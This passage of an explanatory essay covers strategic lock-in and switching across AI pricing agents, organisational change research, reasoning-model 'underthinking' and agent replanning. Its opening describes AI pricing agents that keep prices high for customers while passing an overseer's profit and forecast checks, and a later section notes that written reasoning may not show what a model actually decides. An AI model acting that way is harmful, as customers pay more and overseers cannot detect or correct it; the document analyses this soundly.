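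| 30 | 778 | 778 | 1,080 |
| 45 | 534 | 534 | 1,026 |

Both agents begin with 22.5 units because it has the highest forecast. The results beat the forecast, which makes the choice look even better. Either alternative would earn a firm more if it switched while the other firm did not, but neither agent collects the evidence that would show this.

The firms may be better off not knowing. If both switched to 30 units, each would average only about 882. Their ignorance keeps output low and prices high without any agreement or threat between them, so their customers pay more. An overseer who judged the agents by profit and forecast accuracy would find nothing to correct.

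The proof depends on strong assumptions, most of which favor the AI. In the model, the market's response to any combination of choices never changes, and each agent starts with a finite set of theories that includes the true one. If customers' tastes shifted, forecasts would begin to fail and the agents would have to learn again. Neshenko and Ryall stress that lock-in can happen quickly, but their theorem does not limit how long it takes or imply that the final strategy is always poor.

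The agents also try new options only when they predict a benefit. Requiring occasional random trials would soon correct the table above, which has only three options, but would help little with a huge catalogue. Trying a billion business models at one a day would take about 2.7 million years.

Human managers can get stuck in a similar way. Neshenko and Ryall cite work by Repenning and Sterman on managers who learn only from the results of what they already do, and so invest too little in improving their processes. This can happen even when the managers are rational and entirely honest with one another, so better communication of the kind Argyris wanted wouldn't fix it.

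### What the model leaves to people

Neshenko and Ryall have people change what the agent can consider, by adding a new business model to its catalogue or a new measure of results. In one version of their model, a manager keeps finding new business models and putting them into practice, which restarts learning until the market settles into a new self-confirming equilibrium. Putting a new business model into practice matters because an agent that forecasts low results for it might never choose it.

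They assume that people can sense when their picture of a problem is incomplete and that current AI cannot. They call this their most controversial assumption and leave open how long it will hold. Some of their evidence is already old, such as a 2023 finding that AI systems did much worse than people on abstract puzzles. Lock-in doesn't depend on this assumption. Another AI system could restart learning just as well if it proposed new options and had the authority to test them.

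A manager who could intervene might still decide not to. In the model, a search for a new, cheaper business model is worthwhile only if

ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s/(1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

Here η is the chance that the search succeeds, s is the saving per period, and δ is the value today of one unit of profit next period. The market takes d periods to settle again. With probability ω it returns to high profits and the firm keeps the saving; otherwise competition costs the firm the same amount. K is the cost of the search, φ is the cost of disruption, and V is the value of carrying on as before.

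Suppose η is 0.5, δ is 0.95, d is 2, ω is 0.8, s is 10, and K + φ is 10. The left side is then about 54. For a firm with V = 500, the right side is about 34, so the search is worthwhile. For a richer firm with V = 1,500, the right side is about 83, so the manager should not search. The formula probably exaggerates the richer firm's reluctance, because it treats all profit during the d periods as lost and then subtracts a disruption cost as well.

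Neshenko and Ryall advise firms to let AI agents update their choices frequently within the existing catalogue, while managers review the catalogue less often and decide what to add. They suggest that persistent forecast errors, repeated breaches of limits or a market shock should trigger a review. But in the lock-in they describe, persistent forecast errors have disappeared, so a firm that waited for them might never hold a review. Reviews at fixed intervals avoid this problem.

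They also recommend recording how often the firm tries a newly added business model for the first time. A low number could mean that the agent has found the best strategy or that it has merely stopped looking. Telling these apart requires trying a strategy that the agent expects to do worse than its current one.

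## Firms that restructure too soon, too late or back and forth

Reorganising to abandon a failing strategy may damage a firm more than the strategy did. Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett studied the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. In *Resetting the Clock* (1993), they report that a newspaper's risk of closing rose as soon as it made a change, then declined over time. The newspaper also became more likely to make another change of the same type, and this effect faded too. For example, a weekly that started to appear twice a week would be most likely to change its schedule again when the first change had raised its risk of closing the most.

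Older newspapers changed less readily than young ones, and the effects of a change also depended on when in a newspaper's life it came.

### Why a reorganised firm resembles a new one

The newspaper study tested *structural inertia*, a theory whose best-known version the sociologists Hannan and Freeman published in 1984. They argued that customers, investors and officials favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of medicine, where society wants licensed doctors to treat the sick by accepted procedures and may care less about whether every patient recovers completely.

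An organisation survives by being reliable, and it becomes reliable by repeating the same routines. This repetition also makes it hard to change, and the inertia grows with age and size. A young organisation is more likely to fail because its staff are still learning their jobs and its suppliers and customers don't yet trust it. An organisation that reorganises its core faces these risks again, because it has to learn new routines and build new relationships. An old organisation has more to lose from this, because its risk of failure has had longer to fall.

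Organisation theorists later separated the *process effect* of a change, the disruption of making it, from the *content effect*, the benefit or harm of the new arrangement. In an invented example, a newspaper has a 5% risk of closing each year, and a better format would cut this to 3%. Switching adds ten percentage points of risk in the first year, and this extra risk halves each year after that. The extra risk adds up to about 20 points, while the better format saves two points a year, so it takes ten years for the newspaper's chance of having survived to match what it would have been under the old format. If the newspaper makes a second change soon after the first, with the same disruption and no further benefit, it takes about twenty years.

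The disruption may also spread. In a later version of the theory, a change in one unit forces changes in the units that depend on it, and leaders who can't see these connections underestimate how long the reorganisation will take. This is Ashby's argument for local restructuring, applied to firms.

Nickerson and Silverman (2009), in *New frontiers in strategic management of organizational change*, contrast the extreme view that firms can rarely change successfully with the opposite view that they adapt almost without friction. The evidence supports neither. Several studies found that organisations which changed were no more likely to fail than those which didn't. Hannan and Freeman replied that only changes to an organisation's core are especially dangerous, but tests of that distinction have also had mixed results.

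### Were the changing newspapers already in trouble?

Organisations often restructure because they are doing badly. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) cites five studies in which better performers changed their strategies less. The studies covered furniture and software makers, hospitals, airlines, semiconductor producers and radio stations. If the same was true of newspapers, those that changed would have closed more often even if the changes did no harm.

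This selection effect can be large. Imagine 1,000 newspapers, of which 200 are ailing and have a 20% chance of closing each year, while the other 800 have a 2% chance. Half of the ailing newspapers and 5% of the healthy ones try a change, which has no effect on their chance of closing. Within a year, about 21 of the 140 newspapers that changed close (15%), compared with about 35 of the 860 that did not (4%).

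A decline in risk after a change doesn't prove that the change was dangerous either. In this example, the ailing newspapers close first, so the risk of closure among the remaining newspapers that changed falls from 15% in the first year to about 7% in the tenth. A researcher who saw only the closures might conclude that the changes had been dangerous and that the survivors had gradually recovered.

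A fairer test would compare newspapers in equally bad condition, only some of which changed. If that isn't possible, researchers can look for an outside event that gives all the firms in an industry, troubled or not, a reason to change at the same time.

### Success and persistence after deregulation

Audia and colleagues used two such events, the deregulation of American airlines in October 1978 and of American trucking in 1980. Before deregulation, a federal board controlled airline prices and decided which companies could enter or leave the industry, and trucking companies worked under similar rules. Afterward, airlines could gather passengers at hub airports or sell basic service at low fares, and trucking companies could concentrate on busy long-distance routes. The researchers compared the five years before each deregulation with the five years after it, for 25 airlines and 125 trucking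 companies that carried mainly smaller shipments.

They tracked seven ratios for each company, such as an airline's marketing expenses per mile or a trucking company's average length of haul. A company counted as persistent if these ratios varied little after deregulation. This is a rough measure of strategy, since a trucking company's fuel costs per mile can change even if its managers don't change their strategy. To measure performance, they compared each company's return on sales with the median for its industry.

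They also ran an experiment in which 168 students each managed a simulated mobile-phone company for 13 rounds. They gave randomly chosen students better advice at the start, which made those students more successful. For eight rounds, the winning strategy was to enter new markets, buy radio capacity and spend heavily on sales staff and advertising. Then the simulated government deregulated the industry, growth slowed, and price cuts and alliances worked better. Students counted as persistent if they kept increasing their spending on sales staff and advertising.

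The table gives standardised coefficients. Each is the number of standard deviations by which the second quantity changes when the first rises by one standard deviation, with certain other factors held constant.

| | Airlines | Trucking companies | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of past success on persistence | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Effect of persistence on change in performance | −0.82 | −0.13 | −0.74 |

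All three groups persisted more after greater success. The evidence that persistence then hurt them is weaker, and the trucking figure is only borderline significant. Audia and colleagues measured the change in performance by subtracting a company's earlier result from its later one, but did not hold the earlier result constant. Companies that have had five unusually good years tend to do worse in the next five, because some of their success was luck. Because these companies also persisted more, persistence would look harmful even if it had no effect.

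The published correlations allow a rough check for the trucking companies. The change in performance correlates at −0.44 with past performance and −0.12 with persistence, and past performance correlates at 0.25 with persistence. If we hold past performance constant, the coefficient for persistence becomes (−0.12 + 0.44 × 0.25)/(1 − 0.25²), or about −0.01, so the effect disappears. The persistent airlines were also larger and more successful, and 25 companies are too few to separate these factors.

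The experiment avoids part of this problem because chance decided which students would succeed. But the more successful students had also received more detailed advice about strategy, so some may have persisted because they trusted the advice. The designers also programmed the old strategy to stop working, so persisting was certain to do harm. The experiment is therefore better evidence about why people persist than about how much persisting harms them.

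Most of the students had noticed that the government had changed the rules, but their awareness of the change did not correlate with how much they persisted. The successful students were more satisfied with their results than the others, were more confident in their strategy and their own ability, and had higher goals. They bought about as much information overall, but less from executives who had questioned their judgement. In Argyris's firms, defensive routines kept bad news from the top, but these students ran their companies alone and asked their critics less often.

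A better way to detect the change would not have helped them much, because they already knew about it. Audia and colleagues suggest listening to critics and adding goals that the firm is not yet meeting. Boeing, for example, had the largest share of the aircraft market, so its executives started to track the proportion of new aircraft in airlines' fleets. By this measure, Boeing's own old planes were competitors, because airlines put off buying new ones when prices were high. The new goal made Boeing's position look less comfortable and encouraged the firm to cut costs.

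A firm can be very active and still change its strategy too late. Sull found that the tyre maker Firestone responded to new technology and foreign competition by doing more of what had worked before. Habits of thought and long-standing relationships with customers and employees limited what its managers were willing to try.

But changing quickly does not reliably help. Kim and McIntosh, in *The Faster, The Better*, also studied American trucking after deregulation, and concluded that changing strategy was not enough to ensure survival and that hasty change might hurt performance.

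### When faster change calls for less exploration

Deregulation was a single change that lasted, so a firm that found a good new strategy could use it for years. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, used a simulation to study what firms should do when the environment keeps changing. Continual change gives firms a reason to explore more, because their existing knowledge goes out of date faster, but anything they learn by exploring will also go out of date faster.

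The model is a *multi-armed bandit*, named after a slot machine with several levers. In each period, a firm chooses one of ten policies, which either succeeds and earns one unit or fails and loses one. Each policy has its own probability of success, which the firm doesn't know. The average probability is 0.5. The firm's belief q about a policy's probability of success starts at 0.5. Once the firm has tried the policy, q equals the share of those trials that succeeded.

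The firm chooses policy i with probability

mᵢ = exp(10qᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(10qⱼ/τ),

where τ determines how much it explores. Suppose it has only three policies and believes that they succeed 70%, 80% and 70% of the time. With τ = 0.25, it picks the one it thinks best 96% of the time. With τ = 0.5 this falls to 79%, and with τ = 1 to 58%.

In a stable environment, the firms did best with τ at about 0.56. Firms that explored less tended to settle on a mediocre policy. Those that explored more knew more about the ten policies but made too little use of what they knew.

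Posen and Levinthal then added shocks. Each period had a fixed chance of a shock, which they varied from zero to 32%, and each shock gave every policy a 50% chance of getting a new probability of success. As shocks became more frequent, the best amount of exploration rose slightly while they were still very rare, then fell over most of the range.

With a 5% chance of a shock, a policy keeps the same probability of success for 40 periods on average, and with a 32% chance, for about six. Suppose a firm needs five trials to find a better policy, loses 0.4 units on each trial, and then earns an extra 0.2 units per period from the better policy. It recovers the 2 units it lost after ten periods, so the search is worthwhile if the policy is likely to last for 40 periods, but not if it will last for six. Deciding whether to retrain a machine-learning model involves the same comparison between the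 cost of a change and how long its benefits will last.

Frequent shocks also made the firms switch more often, even when τ stayed the same. Policies that had looked good began to perform worse, so each firm rated the ten policies more alike and had less reason to prefer one over another. An adviser to such a firm might recommend more experiments when it was already running too many.

If the shocks also made all the policies better on average, the firms credited the improvement to the policy they were using and explored too little. This explanation for persistence is simpler than the ones in Audia and colleagues' experiment because it doesn't require satisfaction or pride.

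Posen and Levinthal compare how two car makers responded after fuel prices rose and the American housing market collapsed. General Motors moved resources into an electric car, the Volt, which reached the market in 2010, when oil was cheaper and buyers had less money. Ford put more effort into improving engines and models it already had. The example illustrates the argument but is poor evidence for it, since Posen and Levinthal concede that a later rise in fuel prices could make the Volt worthwhile.

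*Pack Light on the Move* (LiCalzi and Marchiori, 2014) found a more serious weakness in the simulation, which is that the firms never forget old results. If a policy has succeeded in 80 of 100 trials and a shock cuts its chance of success to 20%, the firm needs about another hundred trials before its belief falls to 50%. Over 5,000 periods with τ = 0.5, the firms earned about 0.6 units per period in a stable environment, about 0.2 under the mildest turbulence, and almost nothing under the heaviest, which is no better than choosing at random.

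LiCalzi and Marchiori gave the firms a way to discard old evidence. Once a firm has tried a policy at least 30 times, it compares the average reward in the first half of those trials with the average in the second. It then deletes the first half with a probability equal to half the difference. For example, if the success rate has dropped from 80% to 20%, the average reward has gone from 0.6 to −0.6, and the chance of deletion is 60%. When a deletion occurs, the firm also resets its belief to 0.5 for any policy it has not tried since the previous deletion, in case a policy it had rejected has improved.

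Firms with this rule did much better in a changing environment. The best amount of exploration then fell as shocks became more frequent, without the slight rise that Posen and Levinthal had found. Their more surprising claim, that faster change can call for less exploration, therefore still holds after the correction. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (Stieglitz, Knudsen and Becker, 2015) likewise found that exploration loses value when the environment often changes direction. It treats the size of changes separately from their frequency.

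To apply these results, a manager has to estimate how long the next set of conditions will last. The simulated firms cannot, because they do not know that shocks occur, and Posen and Levinthal see little evidence that real organisations make such forecasts reliably.

### Switching back and forth on purpose

Some firms centralise, decentralise a few years later and then centralise again. In *Being Efficiently Fickle*, Nickerson and Zenger (2002) argue that this can be efficient even when the firm's circumstances are stable. Employees may still take it as a sign that management has no idea what it is doing.

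A heater that can only be on or off works in a similar way. The room gets too hot if the heater stays on and too cold if it stays off. Switching it on and off keeps the room near 20 degrees because the air warms and cools slowly.

A firm's formal structure is like the heater's switch, since managers can usually choose only among a few distinct arrangements. Its informal organisation, meaning the habits, contacts and loyalties of its staff, is like the temperature of the room. When a firm decentralises, people who worked together at headquarters still know whom to call, so for a while the firm has both the independence of the new structure and the coordination of the old one. It gradually loses that coordination as those contacts fade. If it centralises again before they have gone, it can regain coordination while its divisions still have some of their independence. In *Resetting the Clock*,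 which has the same title as the newspaper study, Larsen and Lomi (2018) complain that research on strategic change usually ignores this gradual adjustment and treats change as almost instant.

We can put the argument into a simple model. Let x describe the firm's habits, from 0 (everybody waits for headquarters) to 1 (every division acts on its own). Suppose the firm's loss is (x − 0.5)², so it does best at x = 0.5. Under a decentralised structure, x drifts towards 1 at the rate (1 − x)/T, and under a centralised one it drifts towards 0 at the rate x/T, where T measures how slowly habits change.

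A firm that keeps either structure permanently ends up with a loss close to 0.25. If it switches whenever x reaches 0.3 or 0.7, its average loss is only about 0.014. When T is four years, this means reorganising every T × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 3.4 years. Alternating is better if each reorganisation costs less than about 0.8, which is a little over three years of the permanent firm's loss. If habits changed in a month instead of four years, the firm would have to reorganise every 25 days to get the same benefit, which would be far too expensive.

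A longer dwell time fixed the harmful switching between two aircraft controllers because either one could remove the error by itself. Nickerson and Zenger's argument applies when neither structure can give the firm what it needs, however long the firm keeps it. Keeping a structure longer would then hurt the firm once the habits from the previous structure had faded.

A firm also benefits only if it switches because its habits have moved too far, not because last quarter's results were poor. Otherwise it is reacting to noise, as Deming's funnel operator did. Each switch must also do little enough harm. If reorganising raises the risk of failure as much as the newspaper study suggests, few firms could safely do it every three or four years.

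The main alternative is to run both kinds of organisation at once, which management researchers call *ambidexterity*. An ambidextrous firm puts a new venture in a separate unit, with its own culture and processes, but keeps it under the same senior managers as the existing business. Management And Accounting Web summarises research that found this design far better than the others it compared, with 90% of innovation goals reached. The research uses the newspaper *USA Today* as an example.

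Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger (2012), in *Sailing into the Wind*, compared alternation with ambidexterity by examining decisions and performance over time at *USA Today* and at Hewlett-Packard, which had alternated between centralised and decentralised structures. They concluded that alternation may give better long-run performance, and that ambidexterity can also help within each of the longer periods between switches. On this view, a firm could decentralise for several years and still keep one project under close central control.

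Two well-known companies are not much evidence for a general rule. Both were already used as examples in the research literature, and a firm that failed in its third year from too much reorganising would be unlikely to become one. Outsiders also cannot easily tell planned alternation from indecision. The newspapers that changed once and soon changed again could have been correcting a bad first choice, following a habit of making changes, or trying one remedy after another as each failed. To distinguish these, researchers would need to know what the publishers expected when they made each change and what they had planned to do next.

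## Reasoning models that change approach too soon

Researchers can test how a *reasoning model* would have done if it had not changed its approach, which they can't do with a newspaper that has changed its schedule. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, often at great length, before it answers. The working shows where the model dropped one approach for another, and researchers can restart the model from that point and make it stay with the first approach.

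### Thoughts, switches and underthinking

In this research, a *thought* is a stretch of reasoning that follows one approach. A *switch* is the point where the model leaves that approach for another, often with a word such as "alternatively". A model uses its inner loop when it fixes a slip in its algebra, and changes its strategy when it gives up algebra for geometry. In both cases, its weights and its goal of finding the right answer stay the same.

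Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named premature switching *underthinking* in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They chiefly studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, which resemble OpenAI's o1 but have reasoning that anyone can read. In one example, QwQ had to find points that satisfy two equations. It recognised the equations as ellipses, a good start, but left this approach after 411 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then went through 24 more thoughts and about 7,270 more tokens before guessing the wrong answer.

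Their underthinking score for a wrong answer is

1 − T̂/T,

where T is the length of the whole response in tokens, and T̂ is the length up to the end of the first thought that could have led to the right answer. For the ellipses, the score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. If no thought could have worked, T̂ equals T and the score is zero, because the model had nothing worth staying with.

On average, wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more switches of approach than right ones. This doesn't show that switching causes errors, because the models also switched more on harder problems, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

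Wang and colleagues tested whether the models had abandoned good ideas by showing each thought and the right answer to two other models, which judged whether the thought could have led to that answer. More than 70% of the wrong responses contained at least one thought that a judge accepted. But in a test on 90 thoughts, the judges wrongly accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If these errors are independent, a response made up of six bad thoughts has a 70% chance of containing one that the judges accept. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models had abandoned good ideas.

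### A trial time for thoughts

Wang and colleagues then made early switches less likely. At each step, a language model gives every possible token a score, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. Their *thought-switching penalty* subtracts α from the scores of words such as "alternatively" during the first β tokens of each thought. They settled on α = 3 and β = 600.

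Subtracting 3 divides the odds of a switching word by e³, or about 20. If "alternatively" had a probability of 40%, the penalty lowers it to about 3%. After 600 tokens the penalty ends and the probability can return to 40%. This enforces a trial time, like the delay between the homeostat's trials, but less strictly, because a switch that had a probability of 99% still has a probability of 83% under the penalty. The developer decides only how unlikely to make switches early in a thought, and nobody approves each one.

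On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a set of 30 hard problems, the penalty raised QwQ's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%, although the penalty cut its switching words from 13.8 to 5.7 per response. A prompt that told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea slightly lowered its accuracy, to 72.4%.

The best trial length depended on the strength, α. With α at 3, accuracy on earlier AIME problems was 35.2% for a trial of 300 tokens, 39.8% for 600 and 37.1% for 700. With α at 20, accuracy was highest at 300 tokens and slightly lower for every longer trial. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a long trial should do more harm when α is high, because the model can hardly leave it early.

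### When a switch is worth making

The penalty discourages a model from leaving a hopeless line of reasoning as much as from leaving a promising one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured how often a switch is justified, using logic puzzles, arithmetic games and planning tasks in which a program can work out whether a line of reasoning can still reach a correct solution. Half of the switches that Qwen3-8B marked with a switching word left a line that could no longer succeed.

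Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Know Thy Reasoner*, derive a condition for when switching helps. Suppose a model has two attempts at a problem. It starts with approach i with probability πᵢ, and that approach succeeds with probability θᵢ. If the first attempt fails, the model switches to a random other approach with probability ρ, and otherwise tries the same one again. Compared with never switching, its chance of success changes by

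ρ Σᵢ πᵢ(1 − θᵢ)(θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ),

where θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches.

For example, suppose approach A works 60% of the time and approach B 20%. If the model starts with A 60% of the time, always switching after a failure raises its chance of success by 3.2 percentage points. Switching helps because 32% of all first attempts are failures with B and only 24% are failures with A, so a failed attempt is more likely to have used B. If the model starts with A 80% of the time, switching lowers its chance of success by 6.4 points. Switching makes no difference when the model starts with A two thirds of the time.

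Choraria and colleagues did not test this condition on real models, because a word such as "wait" may mark either a change of approach or just rumination. The formula also assumes that a failed attempt does not affect the next one, but *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that deleting failed branches from a model's reasoning improved its accuracy in mathematics and science. Even a justified switch may therefore leave behind text that misleads the model later.

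Blanket suppression can nevertheless shorten responses to easier problems with little loss of accuracy. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" much less likely hardly changed accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and shortened responses by about 1,000 tokens. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested NOWAIT, which makes such words almost impossible to write, on the harder problems of AIME 2024. Accuracy fell from 62.1% to 55.8% for one model and from 60.4% to 49.2% for another, although the largest model tested did no worse.

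### Testing the abandoned thought

A more selective method has to estimate whether the current thought is worth continuing. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to score abandoned thoughts. If a score exceeds 0.70, it returns the reasoning model to the point before the switch and adds a prompt to explore the idea further. With at most three interventions per problem, this raised the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 36.7%. Intervening at every switch, up to the same limit, lowered accuracy from 20.0% to 18.9%.

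The score was suspiciously sensitive to the threshold, though. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 86.7% with a threshold of 0.70 but 73.3% with 0.69 or 0.71, which is worse than the 79.5% it scored without SmartSwitch.

SteadyThought instead trains the model itself to persist when a thought is promising. Peng and colleagues first had each model work on 1,051 mathematics problems, many of them at olympiad level, and divided its working into steps at the blank lines. They counted a boundary between steps as a switching point if the next step began with a phrase such as "another approach", or if the model was very uncertain on both sides of the boundary. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the next token,

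H = −Σ P(v) log P(v),

where P(v) is the probability of token v. H is zero when one token is certain, and with natural logarithms it is about 1.3 when three or four are equally likely. For Qwen3-8B, 1.3 was the threshold. In one case this test found a model moving from a general discussion of angles to coordinates without using any of the listed phrases. Peng and colleagues chose each threshold so that at least 80% of the boundaries it detected were real changes of direction.

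They then tested each thought by giving the model only the question and that thought, and making words such as "wait", "but" and "however" almost impossible to generate until it reached an answer. They counted the thought as promising if the answer was right. This is better evidence than a judge's opinion because the model completes the solution. However, a model that can often solve the problem from scratch might succeed despite a useless thought. Running the same test with only the question would show how often this happens.

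Each promising thought produced one training pair. The preferred text was the forced continuation that reached the right answer, and the rejected text was everything the model had originally written after leaving the thought. The original response could also be correct, so the training discourages even detours that reach the right answer. For Qwen3-8B, 15,185 thoughts produced 1,757 pairs, and the process used about 105 million tokens. Most of the other thoughts failed the test, and some were too long to use.

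For each pair, training reduces the loss

L = −log σ(β(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂) − γ),

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred and rejected texts, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Here β sets how strongly the gap between them counts (it is unrelated to the penalty's duration), and γ is the margin the training aims for. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the values for the smallest model, a gap of 0.1 gives a loss of 1.17 and a gap of 1 gives 0.31. The model therefore learns to make persistence more likely than switching at that particular point. Averaging per token matters because the preferred text is usually much shorter.

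Training on the rejected texts matters too. When Peng and colleagues trained the smallest model only to imitate the preferred texts, its responses became shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 27.5% to 20.8%. The full method raised accuracy to 30.8%.

### Shorter answers and slightly better ones

Peng and colleagues compared the methods on MATH-500, AIME 2024, a set of school word problems and a set of programming problems. The table gives average accuracy across the four sets, then the changes in accuracy (in percentage points) and token use. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

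| Model | Original accuracy | SteadyThought | Thought-switching penalty | NOWAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | +1.85; −30.0% | +0.50; −1.3% | −2.98; −42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | +4.00; −34.5% | +1.75; −1.2% | +0.87; −22.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% | +2.30; −19.3% | +1.20; −0.1% | −3.85; −25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | +2.93; −20.4% | +0.05; +0.8% | +0.80; −17.7% |

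SteadyThought was the only one of the three to save many tokens and raise average accuracy on all four models. The models were trained only on mathematics, but on the programming problems they used 15.9% to 23.8% fewer tokens and their accuracy rose by 2.9 to 11.4 points. The largest accuracy gain, for Qwen3-8B, is probably inflated. The thought-switching penalty raised the same score by 9.3 points while hardly changing response length, which suggests the original model's score was unusually low. Training in English also made answers to Chinese examination problems shorter and more accurate, so the models had learned more than just to avoid certain English words.

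Testing the objection to blanket suppression requires cases where the model ought to switch. Peng and colleagues collected responses whose first thought was wrong and made the models continue from that thought. Training raised the smallest model's accuracy from 13.2% to 20.3% and Qwen3-8B's from 23.5% to 26.6%, and shortened both models' continuations. The trained models could still leave a bad approach, although Qwen3-8B failed to recover about three times in four. The test did not include NOWAIT or the thought-switching penalty, so it doesn't show how much worse they would have done.

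Some of the improvement may come from finishing within the evaluation's limit of 14,336 tokens per response. In one example, Qwen3-8B found the right coefficients for a polynomial but kept checking them by other methods until it reached the limit without giving a final answer. After training, it answered correctly in 7,413 tokens.

Li and colleagues also found that underthinking mainly wastes tokens. Responses in which Qwen3-8B abandoned a workable hypothesis were about as likely to be wrong as others of the same length on the same task. This comparison may understate the harm, since underthinking makes responses longer. The underthinking labels are also uncertain, because expert reviewers confirmed only 32% of the steps ARBOR flagged.

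In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) used another way to train models selectively, based on the provisional answers a model writes as it works. They rewarded stretches of reasoning that led to a right answer and penalised those that led to a wrong one. Adding this to an existing training method raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%, but lowered accuracy on AIME 2025.

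### Known answers, small models and written reasoning

Both training methods need problems with known answers. A developer can check the solution to an equation, but there may be no agreed answer that shows whether a line of argument in a business plan was worth continuing. SteadyThought doesn't need the answers after training. It also shortened responses to commonsense and medical questions, but those tests had answer keys too.

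Researchers do not seem to have published comparable tests on the frontier models of 2026. SteadyThought's largest model has 32 billion weights, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model or force it to continue an abandoned thought. Size alone may not solve the problem, since Li and colleagues found that underthinking did not become less frequent as models grew from 1.7 billion to 32 billion weights.

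The written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what the model does. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes a test in which researchers made models answer at successive points in their reasoning. In about half of the multiple-choice examples, the model never changed the answer it gave without any reasoning. A change of approach in the text may therefore have no effect on the answer, and a model may change its approach without showing it in the text.

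A model that switches approach too readily in one setting may persist too long in another. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), a record of earlier dead ends made most of the tested agents less likely to change strategy. A penalty on switching could make such agents persist even longer.

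## AI agents that repair a plan or replace it

A reasoning model that abandons an algebraic approach can usually return to it later. An agent that acts on the world can't always go back, because some actions are hard to undo and conditions may change while it plans. Researchers studied how often such agents should reconsider their plans long before language models could act as agents.

### Bold and cautious agents

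In 1991 David Kinny and Michael Georgeff ran experiments in the Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear at random. An agent scores by filling holes before they disappear. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it considers another, while a *cautious* agent reconsiders after every step. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly and planning took little time, cautious agents could do better, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared.

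A simplified model shows how the two factors interact. Suppose that every hole is ten steps away, a step takes one tick of the clock, planning takes p ticks, and a hole has a probability q of vanishing in each tick. A bold agent spends 10 + p ticks on every hole, whether or not the hole is still there at the end. It therefore fills

(1 − q)¹⁰⁺ᵖ/(10 + p)

holes per tick. A cautious agent plans before every step, so it needs n = 10(1 + p) ticks to reach a hole, but it moves on as soon as the hole vanishes. It fills qS/(1 − S) holes per tick, where S = (1 − q)ⁿ is the chance that a hole lasts long enough. The table gives the number of holes filled in 1,000 ticks.

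| Chance that a hole vanishes in each tick | Bold, p = 0.1 | Cautious, p = 0.1 | Bold, p = 1 | Cautious, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 91 | 91 | 50 |
| 2% | 81 | 80 | 73 | 40 |
| 10% | 34 | 46 | 29 | 14 |

With quick planning, the cautious agent overtakes the bold one once holes vanish at a little over 2% per tick. With slow planning it never does, because the cautious agent takes almost twice as long as the bold one to reach a hole, and few holes last that long. A third kind of agent, which plans once but drops the plan if its hole vanishes, would fill 46 holes in the bottom row even with slow planning. It beats both others because it reconsiders only when its plan is worthless.

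Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* extended the experiment to a richer Tileworld, where agents also had to refuel and could build stockpiles. Pollack tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination. The most committed agent scored higher than the least committed one at every rate, though not significantly so in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its lead grew as the world sped up, then shrank as missed opportunities became more damaging. The committed agents could still interrupt a plan for a sufficiently important new option, which may be why they never fell behind.

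Committing to a plan can also save language models many tokens. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) gave about 3,000 questions to agents that had to look up the answers in databases or on Wikipedia. Some agents wrote a complete plan and replanned only if a step failed, while others chose each step after seeing the previous result. With GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, both approaches were about equally accurate, but the step-by-step agents used two to three times as many tokens. The tasks were well defined and used stable sources, which made them much like the slow Tileworld.

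In a less predictable setting, an agent may need to replan before anything has visibly failed. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B with different fixed intervals between plans as it searched a partly hidden graph or played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. An intermediate interval worked best in both tasks. One drawback of planning at every step is instability, since an agent that keeps rewriting its plan may backtrack or alternate between subgoals.

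### Repairing an itinerary or replacing it

An agent that reconsiders its plan must also decide how much of it to keep. *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to revise a travel itinerary after a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable.

In full replanning, a language model turns the traveller's request into a list of requirements, and a constraint solver called Z3 builds a new itinerary that meets them, without trying to preserve the old one. In hierarchical repair, a program called IPyHOPPER replaces only the part of the itinerary that has stopped working, without using a language model. In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

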